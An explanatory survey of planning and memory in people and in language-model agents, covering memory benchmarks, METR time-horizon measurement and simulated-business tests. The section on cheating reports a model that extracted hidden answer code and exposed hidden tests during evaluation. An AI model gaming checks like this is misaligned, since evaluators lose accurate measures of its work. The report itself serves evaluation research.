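Healthy people also forget to carry out their plans. The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer proposed a remedy called the *implementation intention*, which links an action to a situation in the form "if X happens, then I will do Y". The woman might tell herself, "If I pass the wine shop on Wednesday, then I will go in and buy six bottles," instead of just resolving to buy wine this week.

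Psychologists think this works in two ways, according to *Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions*. The situation in the "if" part comes to mind more easily, so the person is more likely to notice it. The plan also creates a strong association between the situation and the action, so seeing the shop reminds her of the wine, and she no longer has to keep thinking about her goal all day.

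In a 2006 meta-analysis, Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 independent tests with more than 8,000 participants in total. On average, people who made if-then plans did better at reaching their goals by 0.65 standard deviations. If results follow a bell curve, the average person with an if-then plan did better than about 74% of the people without one. In most of the studies the comparison group had also set itself the goal, so the if-then plan helped beyond the effect of having an intention.

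Other estimates are lower. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* cites work on planning and health by Presseau and colleagues, in which effects ranged from 0.19 to 0.77 when participants reported their own behaviour but only from 0.14 to 0.37 when researchers measured it objectively. People who have made a plan may exaggerate how well they kept to it. In *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children*, Breitwieser and Reinelt (2026) combined 42 studies with 12,957 participants, whose average age was between ten and eleven, and found an effect of 0.31. At that size, the average child with a plan does better than about 62% of children without one. Together with the objective health measures, this result suggests that the effect may be smaller than 0.65, although the figure for children does not show that the 2006 estimate for all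 ages was too high.

Even an effect of 0.3 is useful for something that takes a minute and costs nothing. The effect also supports Bratman's account of intentions, since a small commitment, made early and stored in the right form, changes what people do later without new deliberation.

### Otto's notebook

A reminder can be kept outside a person's head, and perhaps a memory can be too. In "The Extended Mind" (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address in the notebook and goes there too.

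Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it, because the information was available in her memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed it too, because his notebook does for him what her memory does for her. Otto always carries the notebook, finds what he needs in it easily and trusts it without checking. He also wrote the address down because he accepted it. A phone book in a library meets few of these conditions, so on their account its entries don't count as his beliefs.

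Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto already has a belief about where the museum is before he looks in his notebook. If we said he believed only that the address was in the notebook, we could equally say that Inga believes only that the address is in her memory until she retrieves it. Nobody describes Inga that way, because the extra step explains nothing, and Otto consults his notebook as routinely as she consults her memory.

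In the most influential objection, the philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa argue that a thing doesn't become part of a mind just because the mind depends on it and interacts with it closely. They add that marks on paper, unlike thoughts, have meaning only because people have agreed on how to read them. Clark replies that his argument relies on the notebook entry guiding Otto's reasoning and behaviour as a stored belief would, not on close interaction alone. Whether this is enough depends on what makes something a belief, and philosophers still disagree about that.

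Otto's control over the future does not depend on whether the notebook is part of his mind or a tool that he uses. In either case, he reaches the museum with it and probably would not without it. The practical differences between a notebook and ordinary memory matter more. Someone can steal the notebook or alter an entry, and Otto could not detect a careful forgery. He also needs some memory to use it, since he must still know how to read and have the habit of looking things up. Unlike an alarm clock, the notebook does not alert him when it is time to leave.

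### What the dinner party needs

The woman with severe amnesia can probably want next Saturday's party as much as anyone and choose it over an easier evening tonight, since K.C. and the others valued later rewards without remembering their pasts or picturing their futures. She may also know what a party involves, because people with amnesia often keep the general knowledge they had before their injury. She does not need to relive her decision or picture the party, although a vivid picture might help her notice that she has too few chairs.

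Her difficulty is with facts that are new this week. K.C. had trouble learning new facts as well as remembering events, and anyone in that position forgets the decision to give a party, who is on the guest list, and that the wine is already in the cupboard. P01, by contrast, could still learn new facts despite his severe amnesia. Someone like him could know that he was giving a party, and how far he had got with it, without remembering any conversation about it. Losing episodic memory therefore seems to damage long-range control less than losing the ability to store any new facts.

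For long-range control, people seem to need general knowledge about how things work, an up-to-date record of their goal, situation and commitments, and something to remind them of the relevant part of that record when it is time to act. The record can be on paper, and the reminder can come from an alarm or a friend. The amnesia studies support this only indirectly, because they tested imagining and choosing, not carrying out a plan over several weeks. To test that, a researcher would have to give the woman a calendar and an alarm, then check on Saturday whether she had made dinner.

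## How language-model agents retain information

Suppose a café emails the language-model agent running the shop on Monday to ask for forty chairs on Thursday, and the agent agrees. By Thursday the agent has taken several hundred more steps, and it will send the chairs only if the model still has access to information about the order. A language model by itself keeps nothing from one step to the next, so that information has to be stored in the model's weights, its context window, a summary of earlier events, a searchable store of notes, or the environment.

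### The weights and the context window

Training stores information in the weights, and the text in the context window determines which of that information affects the output. The weights may hold a good deal about how furniture shops work but nothing about an email that arrived on Monday, because they normally stay fixed while the agent runs. Some research systems write new memories into the weights, but Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025), in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, consider these systems typically less capable than commercial ones that store memories elsewhere.

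The email first arrives in the context window. The model processes the whole window at every step, so nothing has to trigger recall. But the simplest scaffolds make room for new text by deleting the oldest, so Monday's email would be among the first text deleted, however important it is. In a test by Hu and colleagues with histories of about 355,000 tokens, GPT-4o, whose window holds 128,000, answered 32% of questions correctly. GPT-5-mini, whose window holds 400,000, answered 63% correctly, although it is also a newer model.

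A model may also fail to use information that is still in its context window. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *LongMemEval* that GPT-4o correctly answered 87% of questions about past chats when it received only the relevant ones, but 61% when those were included in a history of about 115,000 tokens.

### Summaries

Many scaffolds replace old text with a summary instead of deleting it. In *OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026), when the context passes 90% of its budget, a language model summarises the earlier steps and the summary replaces them. The original request and the most recent steps stay in full. If the text still approaches the limit, the software deletes whatever its fixed rules rate as least valuable. Zheng and colleagues kept this memory on in all their comparisons, because without it runs overflowed the context window or lost information needed to finish the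 task.

A summary is in the context window, so it needs no trigger either. However, the model may leave out important details because it writes the summary before knowing what will matter later. Hunt, Nguyen and Gill (2026) simulated this problem in *The Agent Board*. A small model moved database tables one at a time, discovered a setting it had to keep using, started a long job and wrote a note for whoever resumed the work. After the job, it had to state the job's identifier, the number of tables moved, the next table and the setting.

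| What the model had when it resumed | Successes in 20 runs, 10 tables | 50 tables | 200 tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 20 | 19 | 20 |
| Note with contents of its own choosing | 20 | 15 | 1 |
| Note that had to include the four facts | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Vague note | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In 17 of the 19 failures with 200 tables, the note omitted only the number of tables already moved. That number can be worked out from the full history, but not from a note that omits it. A checklist solved the problem because the researchers knew which facts the model would need. In the shop, telling the model to list every open promise would probably save the order, while telling it to summarise the day might not.

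After 200 tables, the note with the checklist took about 640 tokens to read, compared with 8,308 for the full history. Writing the note used more tokens than this saved, so notes reduce total token use only if the agent resumes several times. Hunt and colleagues work for the company whose system they describe, and they tested one small model on an artificial task, so the fall from 20 successes to 1 shows only that such losses can be severe.

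### Notes and databases

The agent can also copy the order into a file or database outside the context window. The copy remains there however much text follows, but it has no effect until a search retrieves it. Some systems search automatically whenever a new message arrives, and others search only when the model issues a query. The search may look for matching words, or it may compare numerical representations of the text to find passages with similar meaning. More elaborate systems let the model revise its query based on the results and search again.

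The system may never store the order. When Wu and colleagues tested two commercial chat assistants in August 2024, Coze often failed to record facts that users mentioned indirectly, and ChatGPT tended to overwrite important facts as the chat went on. Both products have changed since, but any system that selects what to store can make these mistakes.

A search can also miss a record that is worded differently from the query. For example, a keyword search for "shipments this week" would not find "forty chairs for the café by Thursday". In another simulation by Hunt and colleagues, software had to match each finished job to the agent waiting for it, although the two descriptions often used different words. Keyword matching missed 132 of 250 waiting agents, while a small language model that read the descriptions missed 9.

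Even a successful search returns only fragments. Hu and colleagues found that adding keyword search to GPT-4o-mini raised its average score for finding particular passages from 49% to 61%, but its score fell from 46% to 36% on tasks that required understanding a whole novel.

### Files, inboxes and task boards

The environment holds a lot of information that the agent never has to write down. The café's email stays in the inbox, and the chairs stay in the stockroom. The agent gets this information by looking or when something alerts it. Hunt and colleagues describe a shared task board where an agent writes down what it is waiting for and stops running until a relevant post wakes it.

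They also report a case from their own use of the board. An agent asked a worker, a second agent with its own computer, to turn a document into a PDF. The worker stopped with an error and left its files behind. The first agent corrected the document and posted a new task that included what the worker had learned about where to find a missing component. Another worker then took over with no memory of the first attempt.

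The board listed the failed job as done, as it did for all three failures among the 16 jobs Hunt and colleagues examined. The system marks a job as done whenever the worker stops, whether or not it succeeded. If the shop's agent crashes while arranging the delivery and its board also marks the job as done, the agent may later read the entry, treat the job as finished and send nothing.

### Facts that are no longer true

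Suppose the café writes on Tuesday to move the delivery from Thursday to Friday. Both dates may then be in the agent's notes, and a search for the order can return either. If it returns Thursday, the agent has no obvious reason to check its inbox, as it might if it had found nothing.

Hu and colleagues gave agents long lists of numbered facts, some of which contradicted earlier ones, and told them that the higher-numbered fact was always right. GPT-5-mini did best, correctly answering 78% of direct questions but only 28% of questions that combined several facts, such as where a person's spouse died. The length of the list explains much of the difficulty. Another model, o4-mini, correctly answered 80% of the combined questions when the list had 6,000 tokens and 14% when it had 32,000. Both models date from 2025, and current ones may do better.

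*From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) describes Memora, a test of personal assistants that includes outdated information. To answer correctly, an assistant has to combine information from several conversations without relying on anything a later conversation has invalidated.

### Tests of recall

In most tests of retention, a system is given a long history and then answers questions about it. LongMemEval has 500 questions, with histories of about 115,000 or 1.5 million tokens. The questions test whether the system can recall details, combine information from several conversations, reason about dates, notice changes and say when the history contains no answer. Users often reveal the relevant facts incidentally, as when a question about car insurance shows that the user has bought a car. A language model grades the answers, and its grades matched those of human experts more than 97% of the time.

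In August 2024, ChatGPT running GPT-4o correctly answered 58% of a sample of these questions, even with much shorter histories. *Beyond Recall* (2026) reports that published scores for memory systems range from 68% to 85%, depending on the provider, model and test version. It also notes that the user or assistant stated every answer outright, so a system can score well without understanding how a person thinks.

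A 2026 successor, *LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues), tests memory of past tasks instead of conversations. Its 451 questions cover particular websites, such as where things are, how a page responds to an action and which problems recur. The history contains up to 500 earlier attempts at tasks on these sites, or about 115 million tokens. A memory system selects at most 200,000 tokens from this history, and a separate model uses them to answer.

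The best system, which stored the history as files and had a coding agent search them, scored 72.5%. The best conventional retrieval baseline scored 48.5%. The best of the frontier models that received no history scored 14.1%, partly because the researchers kept only questions that at least two of four such models got wrong. Searching files is slow. A coding agent without the researchers' additions scored 69.3% but took about three minutes per question.

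### Using what is stored

A question is a cue for retrieving stored information. If someone asks the shop's agent when the café's chairs are due, it may find the right answer, but it may not recall the date on Thursday morning if nobody asks.

*MemoryArena* (He, Wang et al., 2026) tests whether agents can act on what they have retained. Each of its 701 tasks consists of about seven linked subtasks, which the agent does in separate sessions. For example, an agent may buy a television in one session and need a stand that fits it in another. Thirteen combinations of model and memory completed between 9% and 20% of tasks on average, and none completed any task that involved planning a group trip. *MemoryArena* also reports that agents with near-perfect scores on LoCoMo, an older recall test, do poorly on its tasks.

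These results measure more than memory. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 79% of the purchases in the shopping tasks correctly but completed only 12% of the six-purchase tasks. If each purchase had an independent 79% chance of being right, all six would be right only 24% of the time. The agent had the history of its earlier purchases in its context, and a typical shopping task fits easily into its context window, so many of its errors were probably failures to use information rather than losses of it. A study by He and colleagues found both kinds of failure.

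*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests prospective memory, which MemoryArena does not test because each of its sessions begins with an instruction to act. The benchmark adapts a psychological test for people. An agent goes through a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step, it chooses an everyday activity, such as making coffee. It also selects any postponed tasks that are now due, using a menu that includes decoys. A task might be to take medicine at nine in the evening or to book an appointment when a slot opens. Some cues appear only if the agent checks a source such as its email.

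The score penalises missed tasks and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + false alarms + missed)

In PM-Bench, an agent that does six of ten due tasks, plus two that are not due, scores 12/18, or 67%. The best result was 65.1%. When agents had to check a source other than the clock to find the cue, the best setup completed only 15.8% of the tasks. That setup reminded the agent every 30 simulated minutes to consider checking. It also led to many false alarms, which lowered its overall score to 57.8%.

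When the agent kept a to-do list in its context, it raised the fewest false alarms and scored 62.8% overall. Because the list keeps pending tasks in view, much of the remaining difficulty seems to lie in checking for cues and judging when to act. All the runs used the same simulated week, so the exact figures may not hold for other schedules.

*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) proposes storing unfinished intentions with the evidence for them, and regularly checking which of them, if any, now call for action. For example, if an agent needs the owner's approval before it sends some chairs, the approval should be enough to prompt the delivery, even if the approval message doesn't repeat the order.

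When an agent has to act at a fixed time, such as Thursday, an alarm is simpler than repeated checking. It may also use far fewer tokens. In a simulation by Hunt and colleagues, a model waited 24 hours for a job to finish. It used about 152,000 tokens when it checked every 15 minutes and kept its whole history, and about 200 when an ordinary program woke it at the end.

### Are these agents stateless?

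Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* that external memory does not give language-model agents real continuity. A language model is *stateless*, meaning that it keeps no record of one call for the next. Adding a database puts more text into the model's input but leaves the model itself unchanged. The model's output is partly random and sensitive to small changes in wording, so it may contradict the record it has just received. Two agents can also share one model and some of the same memory, which makes it hard to say what each agent is.

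They are right that the model is stateless, but the agent is stateless only if it consists of the model alone. The agents in MemoryArena follow a loop that includes a memory M:

m = Retrieve(M, current situation)

action ~ π(· | task, current session, m)

M ← Update(M, what happened)

M changes with events and later actions depend on it, so the model and M together have a state in the ordinary sense. Similarly, a computer has a state even though its processor retains very little without its memory chips.

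Whether M is part of the agent or only a tool makes no difference to the agent's control over the future, and the same is true of Otto's notebook. If a note the agent wrote on Monday leads it to send the chairs on Thursday, then what it did on Monday affected what happened on Thursday.

Perrier and Bennett's points about randomness and wording are more serious, because a record provides continuity only if it guides later action. The agents in PM-Bench and MemoryArena often failed to look for information or act on it. Continuity is therefore a matter of degree, and Perrier and Bennett want developers to measure it in each system before and after release.

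They also consider the objection that a model's weights are a kind of memory. They answer that researchers can rarely tell where in the weights a memory is, and that what a model produces from its weights is unreliable. This hardly matters for the café's order, which was never in the weights. The chairs can still go out on Thursday if the owner replaces the model with a newer one and keeps the notes, but not if she keeps the model and deletes every record of the order. For commitments, the notes may matter more to the agent's continuity than the model does.

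### Memory that changes behaviour

The notes that provide much of an agent's continuity can also change how it behaves. In a 2025 LessWrong post, "LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment", Seth Herd argued that developers will give agents lasting memory because agents that learn on the job will be more useful. What the agents learn may then alter how they act, and even how they interpret their goals, in ways that testing before release could not reveal. For example, the shop's agent might note that one supplier's invoices are always correct, and months later stop checking invoices from anyone.

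The evidence since then shows that stored experience changes what agents can do. The difference between 14.1% and 72.5% in LongMemEval-V2 comes largely from access to past attempts, including failed ones, which are the only source of some answers. But the change is not always an improvement. In MemoryArena, an agent using ReasoningBank, a memory system that distils lessons from earlier sessions, completed 12% of tasks on average, compared with 16% for the same model with its full history. Neither benchmark measures whether an agent's goals change as its memory grows, so Herd's claim about skills and habits has better support than his claim about goals.

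## What long-horizon consistency is, and what task length shows about it

An agent needs long-horizon consistency to finish a long task. This means sticking to its goal, keeping a consistent picture of the situation, honouring its commitments and behaving repeatably. A memory test can't establish whether the agent will finish, because it can have a café's order for chairs in its notes and still fail to deliver them.

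### Four ways to fail

Suppose the shop's owner asks an agent to make the website load faster without changing what customers see. Three hundred steps later, the agent deletes the product photos. Deleting them is an effective way to speed up the website, but the agent has lost part of its goal. A test of a single edit would probably miss the problem, because the agent would have read the instruction just before making the edit.

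An agent can also keep its goal but lose track of the facts. *UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) put agents on a grid marked with five letters, each with a hidden effect on the agent's score or energy, and asked them to work out the effects by exploring. One main reason agents failed was that they settled on an early pattern and stuck to it. An agent that wrongly decides after two visits that a letter reduces its energy may plan all its later moves around that mistake, and each move will look sensible given what it believes. Scores fell as the number of letters rose from one to five, but more letters also meant more to learn, so length was not the only difference. The models tested date from 2025.

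Commitments can fail through bad timing. Suppose an agent promises to email the owner when a stock import finishes, but the import finishes just before the agent starts watching for it. The agent then waits for something that has already happened and never writes the email, even though it is able to. To prevent this, Hunt and colleagues built a rule into their task board so that an agent also learns of events that happened before it started watching.

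A single attempt can't show whether an agent behaves consistently across repeated runs. One agent might always succeed at half its tasks and always fail at the rest, while another succeeds half the time at every task. Both average 50%, but the owner can learn which tasks to trust the first agent with. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in one large collection were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Current agents therefore resemble the first agent more than one might expect, though this consistency includes failing every time.

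### Success per step

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, wrote in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps. The simplest model of this assumes that an agent gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before, and that any mistake ruins the task. The agent then completes n steps with probability pⁿ. Its chance of success falls to s after

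n = ln s / ln p

steps.

| Success per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point, which a test of single steps might not detect, but it makes the 50% point ten times as long. When p is close to 1, the 50% point is about 0.69/(1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the length of task an agent can do. The 50% point is one step at 50% accuracy per step, two steps at 71%, four at 84%, eight at 92%, 16 at 96%, 32 at 98% and 64 at 99%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, conclude that tests of short tasks can make progress look slow while the length of task a model can complete is growing exponentially.

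The model doesn't hold if the agent can correct its mistakes. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of steps but immediately repairs nine out of ten. Only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, so its chance of success falls to 50% at 693 steps instead of 69. If every mistake stays repairable, the chance of success need not decline towards zero as tasks get longer. An agent that makes a mistake in 1% of steps, and has a 50% chance of repairing it at each step after that, has about a 98% chance of being on track after a thousand steps. Without repairs, that chance would be about 1 in 23,000.

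An agent can recover from a mistake only if it notices that something is wrong, and some mistakes, such as sending a customer's details to the wrong person, can't be undone. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by METR's Thomas Kwa and colleagues, compared failed runs of an older and a newer model and found that the newer one was much better at adapting to its mistakes instead of repeating actions that had not worked. Agents still seemed to struggle when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information.

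### Adding up numbers

A long task usually requires both a good plan and the ability to carry it out, so failure doesn't show which was missing. Sinha and colleagues isolated execution by giving models the plan and the knowledge they needed. The knowledge was a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. The plan was a series of these words, given one per turn, and the model had to look up each word's number and add it to a running total.

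Seven models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. By turn 15, however, even the best model's chance of having answered every turn correctly had fallen below 50%. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would have stayed above 50% until turn 69. Larger models lasted longer, although the task required no extra knowledge.

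Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so wrong totals carried forward did not by themselves cause the fall. To separate the effect of the text's growing length from the effect of the mistakes in it, they rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

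Both explanations were right. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even with an error-free history, and it fell further as the researchers inserted more errors. They call the second effect *self-conditioning*. A plausible reason is that a list of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total. In models with more than 200 billion parameters, length had almost no effect over 100 turns, but the models' own errors still made later ones more likely.

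Models trained to reason at length before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. They may be less likely to imitate earlier turns, or they may benefit because the software removes their earlier reasoning from the context. Deleting earlier turns also reduced self-conditioning in the other models, while telling them to check their answers did not fully eliminate it. Retaining more information can therefore make an agent less consistent if that information contains many of its own mistakes.

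Sinha and colleagues also tested how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 added 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the simple model, per-step accuracy is about 99.99% for GPT-5 and 99.8% for Gemini. This difference of less than 0.2 percentage points allows GPT-5 to complete a task 18 times as long.

A sum is unusually easy for a long task because the numbers can be added in any order, but its scoring is unusually strict because correcting a mistake later earns no credit. Sinha and colleagues consider success at this task necessary but not sufficient for carrying out long real-world tasks. They also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including simulated shopping and household tasks.

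### How METR measures a time horizon

Few real tasks divide into equal steps, so METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the procedure. Several software engineers attempt each task, typically making about four attempts between them, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite it revised in 2026, METR had no valid times from such attempts and used an expert's figure instead. AI agents then attempt each task repeatedly, and a program scores the results.

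METR fits a curve to each agent's results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here t is the human working time, p is the agent's chance of success, and α and β are the numbers that make the curve fit best. The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds of success. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which the odds are 1 to 1, and the 80% time horizon is the value at which they are 4 to 1.

Suppose β is 0.69, so the odds of success halve each time the task doubles in length. An agent with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes then has odds of 2 to 1 on 30-minute tasks and 4 to 1, an 80% chance, on 15-minute tasks, so its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Across the models in that study, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues had too little data to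 measure a 95% horizon with confidence.

GPT-4 has a 50% horizon of about 4 minutes. The last model METR added to the original plot, in May 2026, was Claude Mythos Preview, which has a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considered values above 16 hours unreliable because the suite had too few tasks that long. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five difficult tasks. One was a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly.

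In November, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, the new suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse when the work required judgement. In one such task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful.

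### Cheating, and the choice of tasks

The score also depends on what counts as success. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it submitted work containing code that would reveal the hidden tests. METR says the resulting horizon depends heavily on how it detects and treats such attempts.

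To see how large the effect can be, suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at 16-hour tasks and passes 50, but cheats in 20 of those 50. Suppose also that its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles.

| Treatment of the 20 cheating runs | Odds of success at 16 hours | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as successes | 50 to 50 | 16 hours |
| Leave out | 30 to 50 | 9.6 hours |
| Count as failures | 30 to 70 | 6.9 hours |

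Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the horizon is meant to predict useful work. But an agent that spends hours finding a way to steal the answer may have kept a clear aim throughout, though not the one in its instructions, so a low score would not mean it was incapable of sustained effort.

Even when agents don't cheat, a horizon applies only to the kind of task in the suite. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, points out that METR's original tasks all allowed automatic scoring, involved no other agents and placed few limits on resources. Agents do less well on OpenAI's own research work, according to company figures reported by the Russian news site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). They completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March,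 and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Success differed much more between kinds of task than between these two lengths, ranging from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) concludes from data like these that METR's chart badly overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can do. The comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to give to agents and may hand over harder ones as the agents improve. Still, the figures are a good reason not to take "16 hours" to mean that AI can do any 16 hours of office work.

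### Ord's half-life

Ord applied the per-step model to METR's results, with minutes of human working time in place of steps. If an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute's worth of work, its chance of success on a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is its 50% horizon, which Ord compares to the half-life of a radioactive atom. This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't simply do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday and Tuesday. It also gives a precise prediction, because S(t) reaches 80% when t = h × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.322h.

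The table compares this prediction with METR's results on its original suite. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported the figures for GPT-5.

| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |

The prediction is too high each time, by a factor of more than three for Opus 4.5. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* instead treats duration as a difficulty rating, like a chess opponent's rating, rather than as a chain of subtasks. In its simplest form, this model puts the 80% horizon at a quarter of the 50% horizon. That is right for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but gives 72 minutes for Opus 4.5, which is still too high, so this model doesn't explain the discrepancy either.

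In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord abandoned the constant rate. A reanalysis of METR's data had added a second number, k, to the formula:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

A k of 1 means that the failure rate is constant, and a k below 1 means that it falls as the task goes on, so an agent that gets through the beginning is less likely to fail later. The estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With k at 0.6, the predicted 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 is 44 minutes, which is closer to the measured 27 minutes but still too high. Matching the measurement would take a k of about 0.48. Ord had expected a low value for Opus 4.5 and was puzzled that the estimate was much like those for other agents. He suggests that there may be too little data on any one model.

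A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make agents appear to become steadier as they work, as Ord noted in 2025, so a k below 1 doesn't necessarily mean that they do. Suppose an agent has a constant failure rate on every task, but its half-life is one hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the rest. Its 50% horizon over the whole set is about three hours, and its 80% horizon is 40 minutes. If every task had the same three-hour half-life, the 80% horizon would be 58 minutes. As tasks get longer, a larger share of the successes comes from the easy half, so the failure rate appears to fall even though it stays constant within each task.

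Zhao proves that the horizon curve alone can't determine how the failure rate changes within a task. Typical curves like METR's are compatible with a rate that falls, stays constant or rises. Repeated runs provide more information. If the failure rate is constant within a task, succeeding four times in a row is as hard as doing a task four times as long, however much the tasks differ in difficulty. The 50% horizon for four successes should therefore be a quarter of the horizon for one. If the rate falls with a k of 0.6, it should be a tenth.

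In an analysis by Merlet Echavarría that Zhao cites, it was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter on average. This suggests that the failure rate rises as a task goes on, as it would if mistakes led to more mistakes. Zhao's own analysis finds no evidence of a falling rate for any model, and some evidence of a rising one for the five strongest models on the original suite. On the revised suite, the evidence for a rising rate disappears when the analysis is limited to tasks that METR timed people doing.

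These conclusions assume, among other things, that repeated runs are independent and that long tasks are not inherently harder per minute than short ones. These assumptions can't be verified from METR's data. Testing them would require repeatedly giving agents the same task at several lengths. Zhao cites later experiments by Hou and colleagues and by Serval that, like Sinha's, vary the length of a task or score it step by step. Zhao wrote the preprint alone and relied on AI tools for much of the mathematics.

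Part of the explanation for Opus 4.5 may lie in the tasks instead. Nguyen and Fithian found that among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly harder for AI, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steeply again. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The 80% horizons of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 lie just below 30 minutes, where one would expect progress to slow. The finding comes from the revised suite, but that suite includes most of the original tasks.

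For a shop owner who needs work to be right four times out of five, 27 minutes is a more useful figure than 4 hours 49 minutes. Many jobs require 99% reliability, and the horizon at that level is almost unknown. Ord notes that the formula with k fits the data about as well as METR's curve but gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long.

### What human working time leaves out

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, regardless of how long the agent takes. An agent with a time horizon of 16 hours may finish a 16-hour task in 20 minutes or need two days. Tasks of the same length can also require very different numbers of steps. A person might spend an hour finding a one-line error or making 500 small corrections. Both count as one-hour tasks, but an agent needs far more consistency to make the corrections. People also need a long time for some things that computers do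 almost instantly, such as routine arithmetic.

The horizon also depends on both the four parts of consistency and ordinary skill. An agent that fails a ten-hour task may have forgotten the goal, misread the situation or never known how to do the work, and METR records a failure in each case. Repeated runs can show whether the agent fails every time, but not why it fails.

Task length is measured in human working time, so time spent waiting doesn't count. The café's order takes the shop perhaps ten minutes of work, spread over four days, which makes it a very short task, well within the horizon of an agent from 2025. Yet the agent has to keep its promise through all the other work it does in those four days. Tests that run a simulated business for months come much closer to measuring whether it can.

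## Tests that run a simulated business for a year

A simulated business tests an agent's persistence by requiring thousands of easy steps in a row. The best-known example, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), gives language-model agents $500 and a simulated vending machine. Backlund and Petersson run Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents.

The agent finds wholesalers with a search engine, orders products by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee of $2. It can't touch the machine, so it instructs a second agent to stock the shelves and collect the cash. Another language model, GPT-4o, writes the wholesalers' replies. A formula simulates the customers by calculating each day's sales from the prices, the day of the week, the season, the weather and the variety of products in the machine.

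Backlund and Petersson made each task simple so that failures would reveal trouble staying on course, not a lack of skill. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and typically used about 25 million tokens. The model saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could save anything in a scratchpad, a list of labelled entries or a searchable database. Each model had five runs and was scored on its final net worth, meaning cash plus unsold stock at wholesale prices.

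| | Mean net worth | Lowest net worth | Mean day on which sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| One person, one run | $844 | $844 | Still selling on day 67, when the run ended |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 |

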